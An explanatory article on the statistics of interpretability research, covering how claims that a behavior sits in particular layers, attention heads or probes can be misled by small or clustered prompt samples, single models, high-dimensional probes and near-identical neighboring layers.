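# Statistical pitfalls in localizing behaviors to layers or components of neural networks

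## How a behavior is traced to a layer or component

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using large amounts of data. Engineers choose the procedure, but they don't decide what each weight ends up doing. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network's internal workings produce its outputs. One of its most common results is the localization claim, which is a claim that a behavior, such as recalling a fact or refusing a request, depends on or is encoded in one part of the network more than in others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes localization as a standard first step before editing a model's knowledge or steering its behavior. Every localization claim is a statistical inference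 from measurements on a finite set of inputs, so it can fail in the same ways as other statistical inferences.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research is on transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. It then turns the last token's final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

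Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's position to another's. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

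The blocks communicate through the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described in the form most researchers now use. A block does not replace the vector it receives. It adds its own output to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

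where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and each term in the sum is what one block added. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can remove or swap a single term and let the rest of the network run as usual. The same property also muddies the results. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so a property that is easy to read at layer 10 may have been there since layer 3.

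Here, a component is any part of the network that researchers can score separately: a layer, a head, a neuron, a learned feature (a direction in the activations that represents a concept), or a connection between two parts, called an edge.

### Score, average, select, report

Suppose the behavior is recalling where landmarks are. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model should continue with "Rome". To find which heads are responsible, a researcher needs to score every head on every prompt, usually in one of four ways.

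A probe is a simple classifier trained on a component's activations (the numbers it outputs) to predict some property, such as whether the landmark is Italian or French. The score is the probe's accuracy.

Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with zeros or its average, and measures how much the behavior degrades. This measurement can still be wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention block's output as if the slice belonged to one head, although the block has already mixed all its heads together by that point. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the faulty scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of top five heads had no heads in common.

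Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the same landmark. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from Rome toward Paris, that component carries something about which landmark is in question. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the swap leaves those facts alone, whereas ablation can disturb all of them at once. With $M$ as the measure of behavior, here the logit of the right city minus the logit of the wrong one, the score on input $x$ is

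$$s(x) = M(x) - M(x \text{ with the component patched}).$$

Patching is slow because scoring every connection exactly takes two runs of the network per connection per input (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*). Many studies therefore use a gradient approximation, which multiplies the slope of $M$ with respect to each activation by the difference between the two saved activations. This scores all connections together with two forward runs and one backward pass. But it assumes that the effect is linear, which may not be true.

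The table below gives invented examples of such scores for five heads on four prompts. Each score is the drop in the logit difference after patching, so a large positive value marks a head that helps the model get the city right.

| Head | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
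| C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| E | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

The researcher then averages each row, because a single prompt may be unusual, and keeps the heads with the highest means or all those above a threshold. If the two highest are A and B, the researcher reports that landmark recall sits in those heads. If the selection also includes the connections between components, researchers call the result a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections said to carry out the behavior. Huang's study follows the same steps with 144 heads, using 100 prompts to choose among them and ending with a list of five.

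### What a high score supports

Patching head A lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on average. This result could lead to several quite different claims, and papers often shift from one to another.

The weakest localization claim is that information can be decoded from a given layer or component. A probe supports only this claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their example. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. An earlier layer may encode something else that causes both the activations and the refusal, or later layers may never use the information. Low probe accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, since the probe may be too weak to find it. Barez and colleagues recommend also training the same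 probe on random labels and counting only the accuracy gained over that control.

Patching and ablation can show that intervening on a component changes the behavior, for the prompts in the sample and the replacement the researcher chose. The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run, as in the table, tests whether a head is necessary for keeping the right answer, while copying Colosseum activations into the Louvre run tests whether the head is enough to restore "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda show that these two tests can give very different results. When a behavior requires two heads together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does nothing. When either head is sufficient, restoring one is enough and corrupting one has no effect. Heads D and E could be such a redundant pair and still score near zero. Joshi and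 colleagues set a stricter standard for calling a component "necessary", arguing that an average shift over many prompts does not establish that the component was necessary on any particular one.

A further claim is that intervening on a component changes this behavior more than it changes others. Some heads matter for nearly everything, and removing one will hurt landmark recall along with arithmetic and grammar. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of a component's effect on the target behavior divided by the sum of its effects on that behavior and a set of control behaviors. In a similar test by Huang, intervening on the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word in the copying task by 0.412 nats (units of natural logarithm) on fresh prompts, against an average of 0.029 for randomly drawn groups of five. These heads clearly matter more than other heads,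 but it is much less clear that they matter for copying in particular. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on an arithmetic task by 0.139 nats, and about 8% of random groups had a margin at least as large. In a rerun with 500 prompts, the margin shrank to 0.056 nats and the share of random groups that matched it rose to 27%. Huang concludes only that the experiment supports an intervention effect.

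Hardly any experiment in the standard pipeline can establish the strongest claim, that one component and no other does the job. In GPT-2 small, certain heads copy the right name to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". When researchers ablated those heads, backup heads that are normally idle in this task became active and took over much of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablating a head with such backups would show only about 30% of its ordinary effect, and more components can do the job than normally do it.

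Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing what each claim asserted with what its method could establish. In roughly half, readers could take the wording as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on reading verbs like "encodes" as causal, though some researchers use them loosely, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. Still, the mismatch is common enough that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists measuring one quantity and making claims about another among four basic kinds of failure in the field.

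### The statistics in the table

Statisticians call the quantity a researcher wants to know the estimand. For head B it is the mean effect of patching over all landmark prompts of this kind, including the ones nobody wrote down. The estimator is the procedure for approximating it from data, here the average over the sampled prompts:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i).$$

It gives 1.2 for head B. Méloux and colleagues argue that all circuit finding is estimation in this sense, although researchers rarely report any measure of uncertainty.

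The standard error measures how much the average typically varies from one sample of prompts to another. It equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Head B's scores have a standard deviation of 1.28, so its standard error is 1.28/2 = 0.64, four times head A's.

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true mean 95% of the time. With only four prompts, the interval extends 3.18 standard errors to either side of the sample mean, compared with 1.96 for large samples. This gives −0.83 to 3.23 for head B and 0.78 to 1.22 for head C. Head C's effect is clearly above zero, while head B's could be zero. Head B was still selected because the selection rule uses only the means.

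A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated null hypothesis were true. By a standard t-test, a mean at least this far from zero would occur about 16% of the time if head B had no average effect, so p = 0.16. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists common mistakes in reading p-values, including treating the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true and treating a failure to reject the null hypothesis as proof of it. It would be a mistake of the second kind to conclude from p = 0.16 that head B has no effect.

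The bootstrap repeats the analysis on samples redrawn with replacement from the data to measure how much the result varies. Four prompts allow 256 equally likely redraws, few enough to check them all. Heads A and B rank highest in 152 of them and heads A and C in the other 104, so the claim "landmark recall sits in heads A and B" would name a different pair in about four redraws out of ten. Head B ranks in the top two almost entirely because of prompt 2. Without that prompt, its mean falls to 0.6, while head C's is 1.03. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two selections as the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members in either, which is 1/3 for {A, B} and {A, C}.

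### Where the randomness comes from

A trained network gives the same score every time it is run on the same prompt with the same patch. The variation behind a standard error comes from which inputs and which network the researcher happened to use.

The choice of prompts is the obvious source of variation. Head B's scores range from 0.2 to 3.0 across the four landmarks, and a different four would have given a different average. Circuits chosen from such averages can change considerably when researchers sample new prompts.

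Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the result depends on the choice of contrasting prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation to locate where the model represents the language. Contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates where the model determines which attribute to recall. A pair about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, leaders of different countries, would miss any component that identifies the answer as a country. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing how the prompt is corrupted or how the behavior is measured could change the result of the localization. These choices by the analyst can affect the published list of heads much as chance does.

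The training seed is the random number that fixes a network's starting weights and often the order of its data. Two networks that differ only in their seed can behave alike and still use different heads. Barez and colleagues review evidence that what networks represent, and when in training they learn it, is largely consistent across seeds. But they also review evidence that the components that carry out an algorithm can change within a single training run while the algorithm persists, so an explanation that held at one checkpoint (a saved stage of training) may not hold at the next.

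Results can also differ between models. When Huang repeated the copying experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the selected heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001) that those in GPT-2 small had failed.

A standard error covers only the sources of variation that the researcher sampled. The standard errors in the table come from four prompts, with one contrast per prompt, one seed and one model. They measure how much head B's average might change with new landmarks. To learn whether other language models recall landmarks in a corresponding head, a researcher would have to sample more models, because the table covers only one.

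## Small samples and what counts as an observation

A component's average score varies less from sample to sample as the number of prompts grows. How quickly it settles depends on how much the component's effect differs between prompts. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. With $n$ independent prompts, the standard error as a fraction of the mean is

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{\text{mean}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

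In the invented landmark scores, $c$ is 0.16 for head A and 1.06 for head B. The table below applies the formula to $c = 0.5$ and $c = 1$. Its last two columns give the chance that a sample ranks two heads in the wrong order when their true mean effects are 1.0 and 0.9 and their errors are independent.

| Prompts | Relative error, c = 0.5 | Relative error, c = 1 | Wrong order, c = 0.5 | Wrong order, c = 1 |
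|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2% | 22.4% | 25% | 37% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 7% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 3.2% | under 0.001% | 1% |

The standard error of the difference between two independent averages is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}$. With $c = 1$ and 100 prompts, this is about 0.13, which is larger than the true gap of 0.1. The weaker head therefore has the higher average in 23% of samples. The number of prompts needed to tell two heads apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a 1% gap takes about a hundred times as many prompts as a 10% gap.

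Researchers usually score both heads on the same prompts, so the errors are rarely independent. If the heads' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the chance of a wrong order at $c = 1$ and 100 prompts drops from 23% to 5%. If one head tends to do more when the other does less, as backup heads might, the correlation is negative, and at −0.5 the chance rises to 27%. Subtracting one head's score from the other's on every prompt and analyzing the differences accounts for the correlation in either case. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also recommends this when the same items recur across conditions. Méloux and colleagues measured how much the effects of a circuit's edges vary across inputs, and they warn that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

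### Prompts built from templates

All of this assumes that $n$ counts independent prompts, and often it doesn't. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small completes the sentences about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it to 26 attention heads. They generated their prompts by putting random names, places and objects into 15 sentence templates. Their patching results average over more than 200 pairs of prompts, some of their other checks use 500 or 1,000 samples, and they measured the model's overall performance on 100,000. These samples all come from the same 15 templates, so they aren't independent prompts.

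Two prompts from one template share their word order and most of their words, so a head will tend to have similar effects on both. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

If every prompt in a group of $m$ has correlation $\rho$ with the other $m - 1$, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect,

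$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}}.$$

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where people from the same neighborhood give similar answers.

If 1,000 prompts come from 15 templates and $\rho = 0.2$, each template supplies about 66.7 prompts. The design effect is then $1 + 65.7 \times 0.2 = 14.1$, so the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 71 independent ones. For a head with $c = 1$, the relative standard error is 11.9%, compared with the 3.2% in the table. Generating more prompts from the same templates barely helps. Ten thousand would be equivalent to 74.6 independent prompts, and the effective number can never exceed the number of templates divided by $\rho$, which is 75 here. With 10 prompts from each of 100 templates,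 1,000 prompts would be equivalent to 357 independent ones.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and a researcher would have to estimate $\rho$ from the scores. Similar values occur in other research on language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals chatbots name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. This reduction did not apply to comparisons between models, because every model answered every prompt and differences between prompts largely canceled out. Similarly, when a researcher compares two heads, the relevant $\rho$ is that of the difference between their scores, which may be smaller than the $\rho$ for either head alone.

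When groups differ in size, researchers can compute the standard error directly from the data. The clustered standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adds to the ordinary variance a term for every pair of scores in the same group, so it grows when scores in a group deviate from the average in the same direction. Neuroscientists have long had the same problem when they record many cells from a few animals. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) warns that ignoring the grouping, a mistake usually called pseudo-replication, makes standard errors too small and produces false positives.

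If a claim is only about sentences from those 15 templates, randomly filled prompts are independent draws and the ordinary standard error is correct. But Wang and colleagues describe indirect object identification as a natural language task, and a reader will take the circuit to be about English sentences in general. The sample for that broader claim is the set of templates, not the individual prompts.

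A dispute about a mathematics benchmark shows how much can depend on what counts as an observation. *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates, made 50 variants from each, and reported that 25 language models did consistently worse on the variants than on the originals. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models, using a regression that gives each template its own baseline difficulty and resampling whole templates instead of single questions. Only 8 of the 20 models individually showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may also have become worse, by amounts too small to detect with 100 templates, but the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all answered variants of the same 100 questions.

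Wording can matter even more for probes. Several groups have tried to use a model's activations to determine whether it can distinguish a test from ordinary use. They average the activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on ordinary prompts, and score how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and put the same task text in all 36 combinations. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size was +0.94 with one combination and −0.82 with another, though the two differed only in how they suggested ordinary use.

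Noël then asked how reliably such scores could rank the models. With $k$ wordings and $n$ blocks of items, the reliability is

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{wording}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{item}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}},$$

where $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models, $V_{\text{wording}}$ and $V_{\text{item}}$ measure how differently the models respond to particular wordings and items, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remainder. A value of 1 would be perfect, and 0.8 is the conventional target. One wording gave 0.018. Unlimited items would raise that only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. The models themselves accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Four models are too few to pin these numbers down, and on two other model families the reliability of the same design varied considerably. In all three families,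 though, the choice of wording mattered more than the choice of items.

### One model is one observation about models

The same arithmetic applies to models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide for psychologists who experiment on language models, describes the typical error of treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who runs 1,000 prompts through GPT-2 small has at most 1,000 observations of that model, and only one observation to support a claim about language models in general.

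Suppose that a kind of head has an average effect of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between models and 1.0 between prompts. With $M$ models and $N$ independent prompts in total, each run on a single model, the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{N}}.$$

Running 1,000 prompts on one model gives a standard error of 0.30, while splitting the same total across ten models, with 100 prompts each, gives 0.10. The researcher with one model would calculate a standard error of 0.03 and would not see that it is too low, because the data contain no information about $\sigma_{\text{model}}$.

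The population of models is harder to define. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats the sampled unit as a model instance, which is one architecture with one set of starting weights, trained on one dataset. Nobody has a representative sample of these instances, because companies and laboratories release the models that suit their own purposes. It is also unclear what would count as finding the same thing in a second model, since head 1 of layer 3 need not do the same job in two networks, even if they have the same architecture and training data.

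Trott therefore distinguishes five ways in which a finding could carry over. Components in different models could perform the same function, sit at the same absolute or relative depth, emerge at the same point in training, have the same relations to other components, or occupy corresponding regions of weight space. A claim that some head performs a function needs only the first correspondence to generalize, but a claim about "layer 3" also needs depth to match across models.

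To test two of the five, Trott examined heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of models released for research, using nine training seeds at each of four sizes. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every network, and a single curve fitted to all the networks explained 95% of the variance in the strongest head's attention. Their location varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and agreement between sizes was low. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. Still, the layer changed even for a simple head in networks that differ only in their seed, which is close to the easiest case there is.

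Trott also considers the objection that interpretability is about individual models. A company monitoring one deployed system doesn't need its findings to hold for other models. That seems right, and such a company needs many varied prompts more than many models. But the objection doesn't apply to a paper whose title is about language models in general.

Some findings do carry over between models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took a direction in the residual stream that makes one model refuse requests and translated it into other models with a linear map. They tested 11 models, which make 110 ordered pairs. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the translated direction produced 54% of the effect of the receiving model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the map's training data raised this to 102%.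 The layer generalized less well than the existence of a refusal direction. They used the layer at half of each model's depth, except in Qwen2.5-72B, whose own direction was effective only at three quarters.

The 110 pairs are not independent observations, because each model appears in 20 of them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling models, which made them two to three times wider than intervals calculated over pairs. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the 110 pairs carried about as much information as 12 to 27 independent ones. The 95% interval around the 54% runs from 37% to 70%.

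*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) extends the idea to more levels. For its pooled patching results, it resamples models, then datasets within each model, then pairs of examples within each dataset. But resampling models requires having enough of them. *A validity-guided workflow* advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptive and not generalizing them beyond the models tested.

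### Probes with more dimensions than examples

Probes have a further problem with small samples. If a model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe has 4,096 weights to adjust. Suppose a researcher has 200 examples, each with a label of +1 or −1. Reproducing every label exactly means finding weights $w$ that solve

$$Xw = y,$$

where $X$ holds the 200 activation vectors and $y$ the labels. That is 200 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless some of the activation vectors are combinations of others, there are infinitely many solutions, and this is true whatever the labels are. The probe would fit the results of 200 coin flips perfectly.

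In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out exactly when this happens. For $N$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions (no $d$ or fewer of them linearly dependent), the fraction of all possible two-way labelings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

$$P(N, d) = 2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The fraction of labelings of $N$ examples that a linear probe on $d$ dimensions can separate is 1 whenever $N \le d$, and 1/2 when $N = 2d$. A probe on 4,096 dimensions can therefore separate any labeling of up to 4,096 examples, half of all labelings of 8,192, and practically none of 10,000. If such a probe classifies 200 training examples perfectly, that is no evidence about the model.

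On held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit the probe, a probe trained on coin flips is right only about half the time. But a probe can learn something real even when it has more dimensions than examples. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, review how classical methods became unstable as the number of measured features grew, but they conclude that dimensionality itself is rarely the fundamental obstacle if the data have a simple enough structure. This applies to probes on large models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. In the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a probe with 8,192 weights needed only about 15 labeled examples to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, while a probe with 896 weights in the half-billion-parameter version needed about 1,800.

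Held-out accuracy can still mislead if the same word occurs in both the training and the test examples, because the probe can memorize that word's label and appear to generalize. The random-label control guards against this. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed it in 2019 under the name "control tasks" and, as Noël recounts, used "selectivity" for the difference between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones. If a probe has 90% accuracy on the real labels and 85% on random ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorize.

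Noël adapted the control to the probes for recognizing tests by scrambling the labels that define the direction and leaving the rest of a published method unchanged. Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, the directions from scrambled labels reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. This is partly because the scoring rule takes the best layer and ignores the sign of the separation, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero.

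Beating a random-label control does not show that a probe detects the property the researcher had in mind. In Noël's study, one class consisted of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts separated the two almost perfectly, so a probe could beat its control by detecting multiple-choice formatting.

The number of labels can also change where a signal appears to be. Wu and Wei compared two probes on one layer of Qwen2.5. One used only the last token of the prompt, and the other learned a weight for each of the last 64 tokens. Error was the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen false statement and a randomly chosen true one in the wrong order.

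| Model size | Lead of the last token, 100 labels | Lead of the learned weights, 10,000 labels | Learned weights lead from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.028 | 0.046 | 3,162 labels |
| 7 billion | 0.057 | 0.040 | 1,000 labels |
| 32 billion | 0.065 | 0.025 | 316 labels |

A researcher with 100 labels would conclude that information about truth is best read at the last token, but with 10,000 labels and the same model, they would conclude that it is spread over many tokens. The simpler last-token probe probably does better with 100 labels because they are too few to learn the extra weights of a probe that reads many tokens. Wu and Wei compared all the layers at only one sample size, 100,000 labels, where the best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network. It is therefore still unclear whether the best layer also changes with the number of labels.

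### How few pairs are too few

When templates or models are the real observations, samples often shrink to four or five. A common choice for such data is the signed-rank test. Suppose a researcher ablates a chosen head and a control head in each of five models. The test takes the five differences, ranks them by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the choice of head made no difference, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all $2^n$ patterns of signs would be equally likely. The most extreme pattern, with every difference in the predicted direction, has probability

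$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{2^n}.$$

With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, so the test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the effects are. With five pairs the minimum is 1/32, or 0.031, but one difference in the wrong direction raises the p-value to at least 1/16. These values are for a one-sided test, which requires the researcher to choose the direction in advance. A two-sided test doubles them, so it needs at least six pairs to reach the threshold. A t-test can give smaller p-values, but it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and four numbers are too few to check that.

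A nonsignificant result from four pairs is therefore uninformative, and larger samples can have a milder form of the same weakness. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a software study, gives a convenient formula for the smallest effect that $n$ paired differences with standard deviation $s$ will detect 80% of the time, in a two-sided test at 0.05:

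$$\mathrm{MDE} = \left(t_{0.975,\,n-1} + t_{0.80,\,n-1}\right)\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The two $t$ values come from standard tables and sum to about 2.8 for large samples. Head B in the landmark example had four scores with a standard deviation of 1.28, so the smallest detectable effect is $(3.18 + 0.98) \times 0.64 = 2.7$. If the true effect were 1.2, the average measured for Head B, the researcher would need 11 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it.

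Showing that head B matters more than head C is much harder, because their averages differ by only 0.2 and the differences on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 1.37. Solving the formula for $n$ gives about 370 independent prompts. If the differences have an intraclass correlation of 0.2 within templates, then 15 templates are equivalent to at most 75 independent prompts, however many prompts the researcher generates from them. With ten prompts per template, the researcher would need about 104 templates.

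Rare behaviors need even larger samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a drop in a model's harmful-answer rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per group, for 80% power in a one-sided test. Detecting that an ablation halves the rate of a similarly rare failure would take about as many per group if the researcher used separate prompts with and without the ablation.

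There seems to be no survey of sample sizes in interpretability papers, so it is hard to say how many published claims fall short of such figures. Sample sizes vary widely between papers. Huang chose among 144 heads with 100 prompts, while *How Language Models Compress and Compare* used 120 examples per dataset for most of its datasets, on 14 models.

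## Neighboring layers carry almost the same information

More prompts make each layer's score more precise, but they may still not separate one layer from the next. Each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so the stream after layer 15 is mostly the stream after layer 14. Suppose a probe reads the stream along a direction $w$. Its output after the next layer is its old output plus whatever the new update $u$ contributes along $w$. If that contribution is unrelated to what was already there, the two outputs have a correlation across inputs of

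$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q}}, \qquad q = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot u)}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot h_\ell)}.$$

If an update adds 11% new variance along the probe's direction, the correlation between neighboring layers is still 0.95, and if it adds 2%, the correlation is 0.99. The correlation falls well below these values only when a layer writes a lot of new information along this direction. Such a change would be good evidence for a localization claim, but it would appear as a jump in the probe's score between two layers rather than as a high score at one of them.

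This argument applies to any score computed from the stream, including the effect of patching the whole stream at a given layer. It doesn't apply to ablations of a single layer's own output, because those measure the layer's update to the stream, and consecutive updates may not be similar.

### How similar adjacent layers are

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, compared every pair of layers in 13 language models with between 1.6 and 14 billion parameters. They ran 512 short texts through each model and averaged each text's activations over its tokens. Their measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations, with one row per text and the average row subtracted, then

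$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if one layer's activations are a rotated or rescaled copy of the other's.

Of the 417 adjacent pairs in these models, 403 had a CKA of at least 0.8. Usama and Jung emphasize that similar non-adjacent pairs outnumber similar adjacent pairs by 3.6 to 15.9 times. This is partly because there are many more non-adjacent pairs. In Qwen3-4B, 32 of 35 adjacent pairs reached 0.8, compared with 114 of 595 non-adjacent pairs. But in SmolLM3-3B, 555 of 595 non-adjacent pairs also reached 0.8, so by this measure nearly any two layers of that model are alike.

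CKA is biased upward when there are fewer texts than dimensions. For two unrelated sets of random activations with $d$ dimensions and $n$ texts, CKA is about $d/(d+n)$, which is 0.875 for Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions and 512 texts. Real activations vary in far fewer directions than random ones, which makes the bias smaller. It must be much smaller than that here, because only 125 of the model's 351 non-adjacent layer pairs reached 0.8. Still, a CKA of 0.8 from a few hundred texts is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds.

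Other researchers compare layers using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between a token's vectors at two layers. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, found that adjacent states in Gemma3-1B were highly similar and that the changes added up across more layers. *OrthoRank* (2025) describes the same pattern in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B and attributes it to the connections that carry the stream past each block. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports that similarity between successive layers exceeded 95% in some later layers, such as layers 23 to 28 in one case, and was lower in others.

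A single large coordinate can make cosine similarity misleadingly high. If one coordinate holds 95% of the squared length of both vectors, with the same sign, the cosine is about 0.95 even when the other coordinates are unrelated. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that many early layers of LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked words, look almost identical, and that much of the similarity comes from a single outlier. Removing the largest outlier from Llama-3.1-8B barely changed the similarities between its layers.

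The two measures can also disagree about the same model. The early layers of Llama-3.1-8B are quite distinct by cosine similarity, but all 31 pairs of adjacent layers in the model have a CKA of at least 0.8. CKA ignores rotations, and a probe trained separately on each layer can adapt to them, so CKA is probably the better guide to whether two layers will have similar probe scores. Cosine similarity matters more when a researcher reuses the same direction at several layers.

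Some neighboring layers do differ sharply. In the masked diffusion model that *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) examines, CKA is 0.938 between layers 4 and 5, drops to 0.162 between layers 5 and 6, and is close to its maximum from layer 6 onward. These values would support a claim that something changes at layer 6 of this model, but not a claim that a behavior is located in layer 9 rather than layer 10.

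A small change to the stream can also have a large effect on the output. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) replaced the step from one layer to the next with a simple map that treats each token separately, and measured the change in the model's predictions. In most of the seven models, predictions changed more where the map fitted worse. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. So a high CKA does not guarantee that two layers' scores for a behavior are correlated at 0.95. A researcher has to calculate that correlation from the scores on individual prompts.

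### Weights spread over several layers

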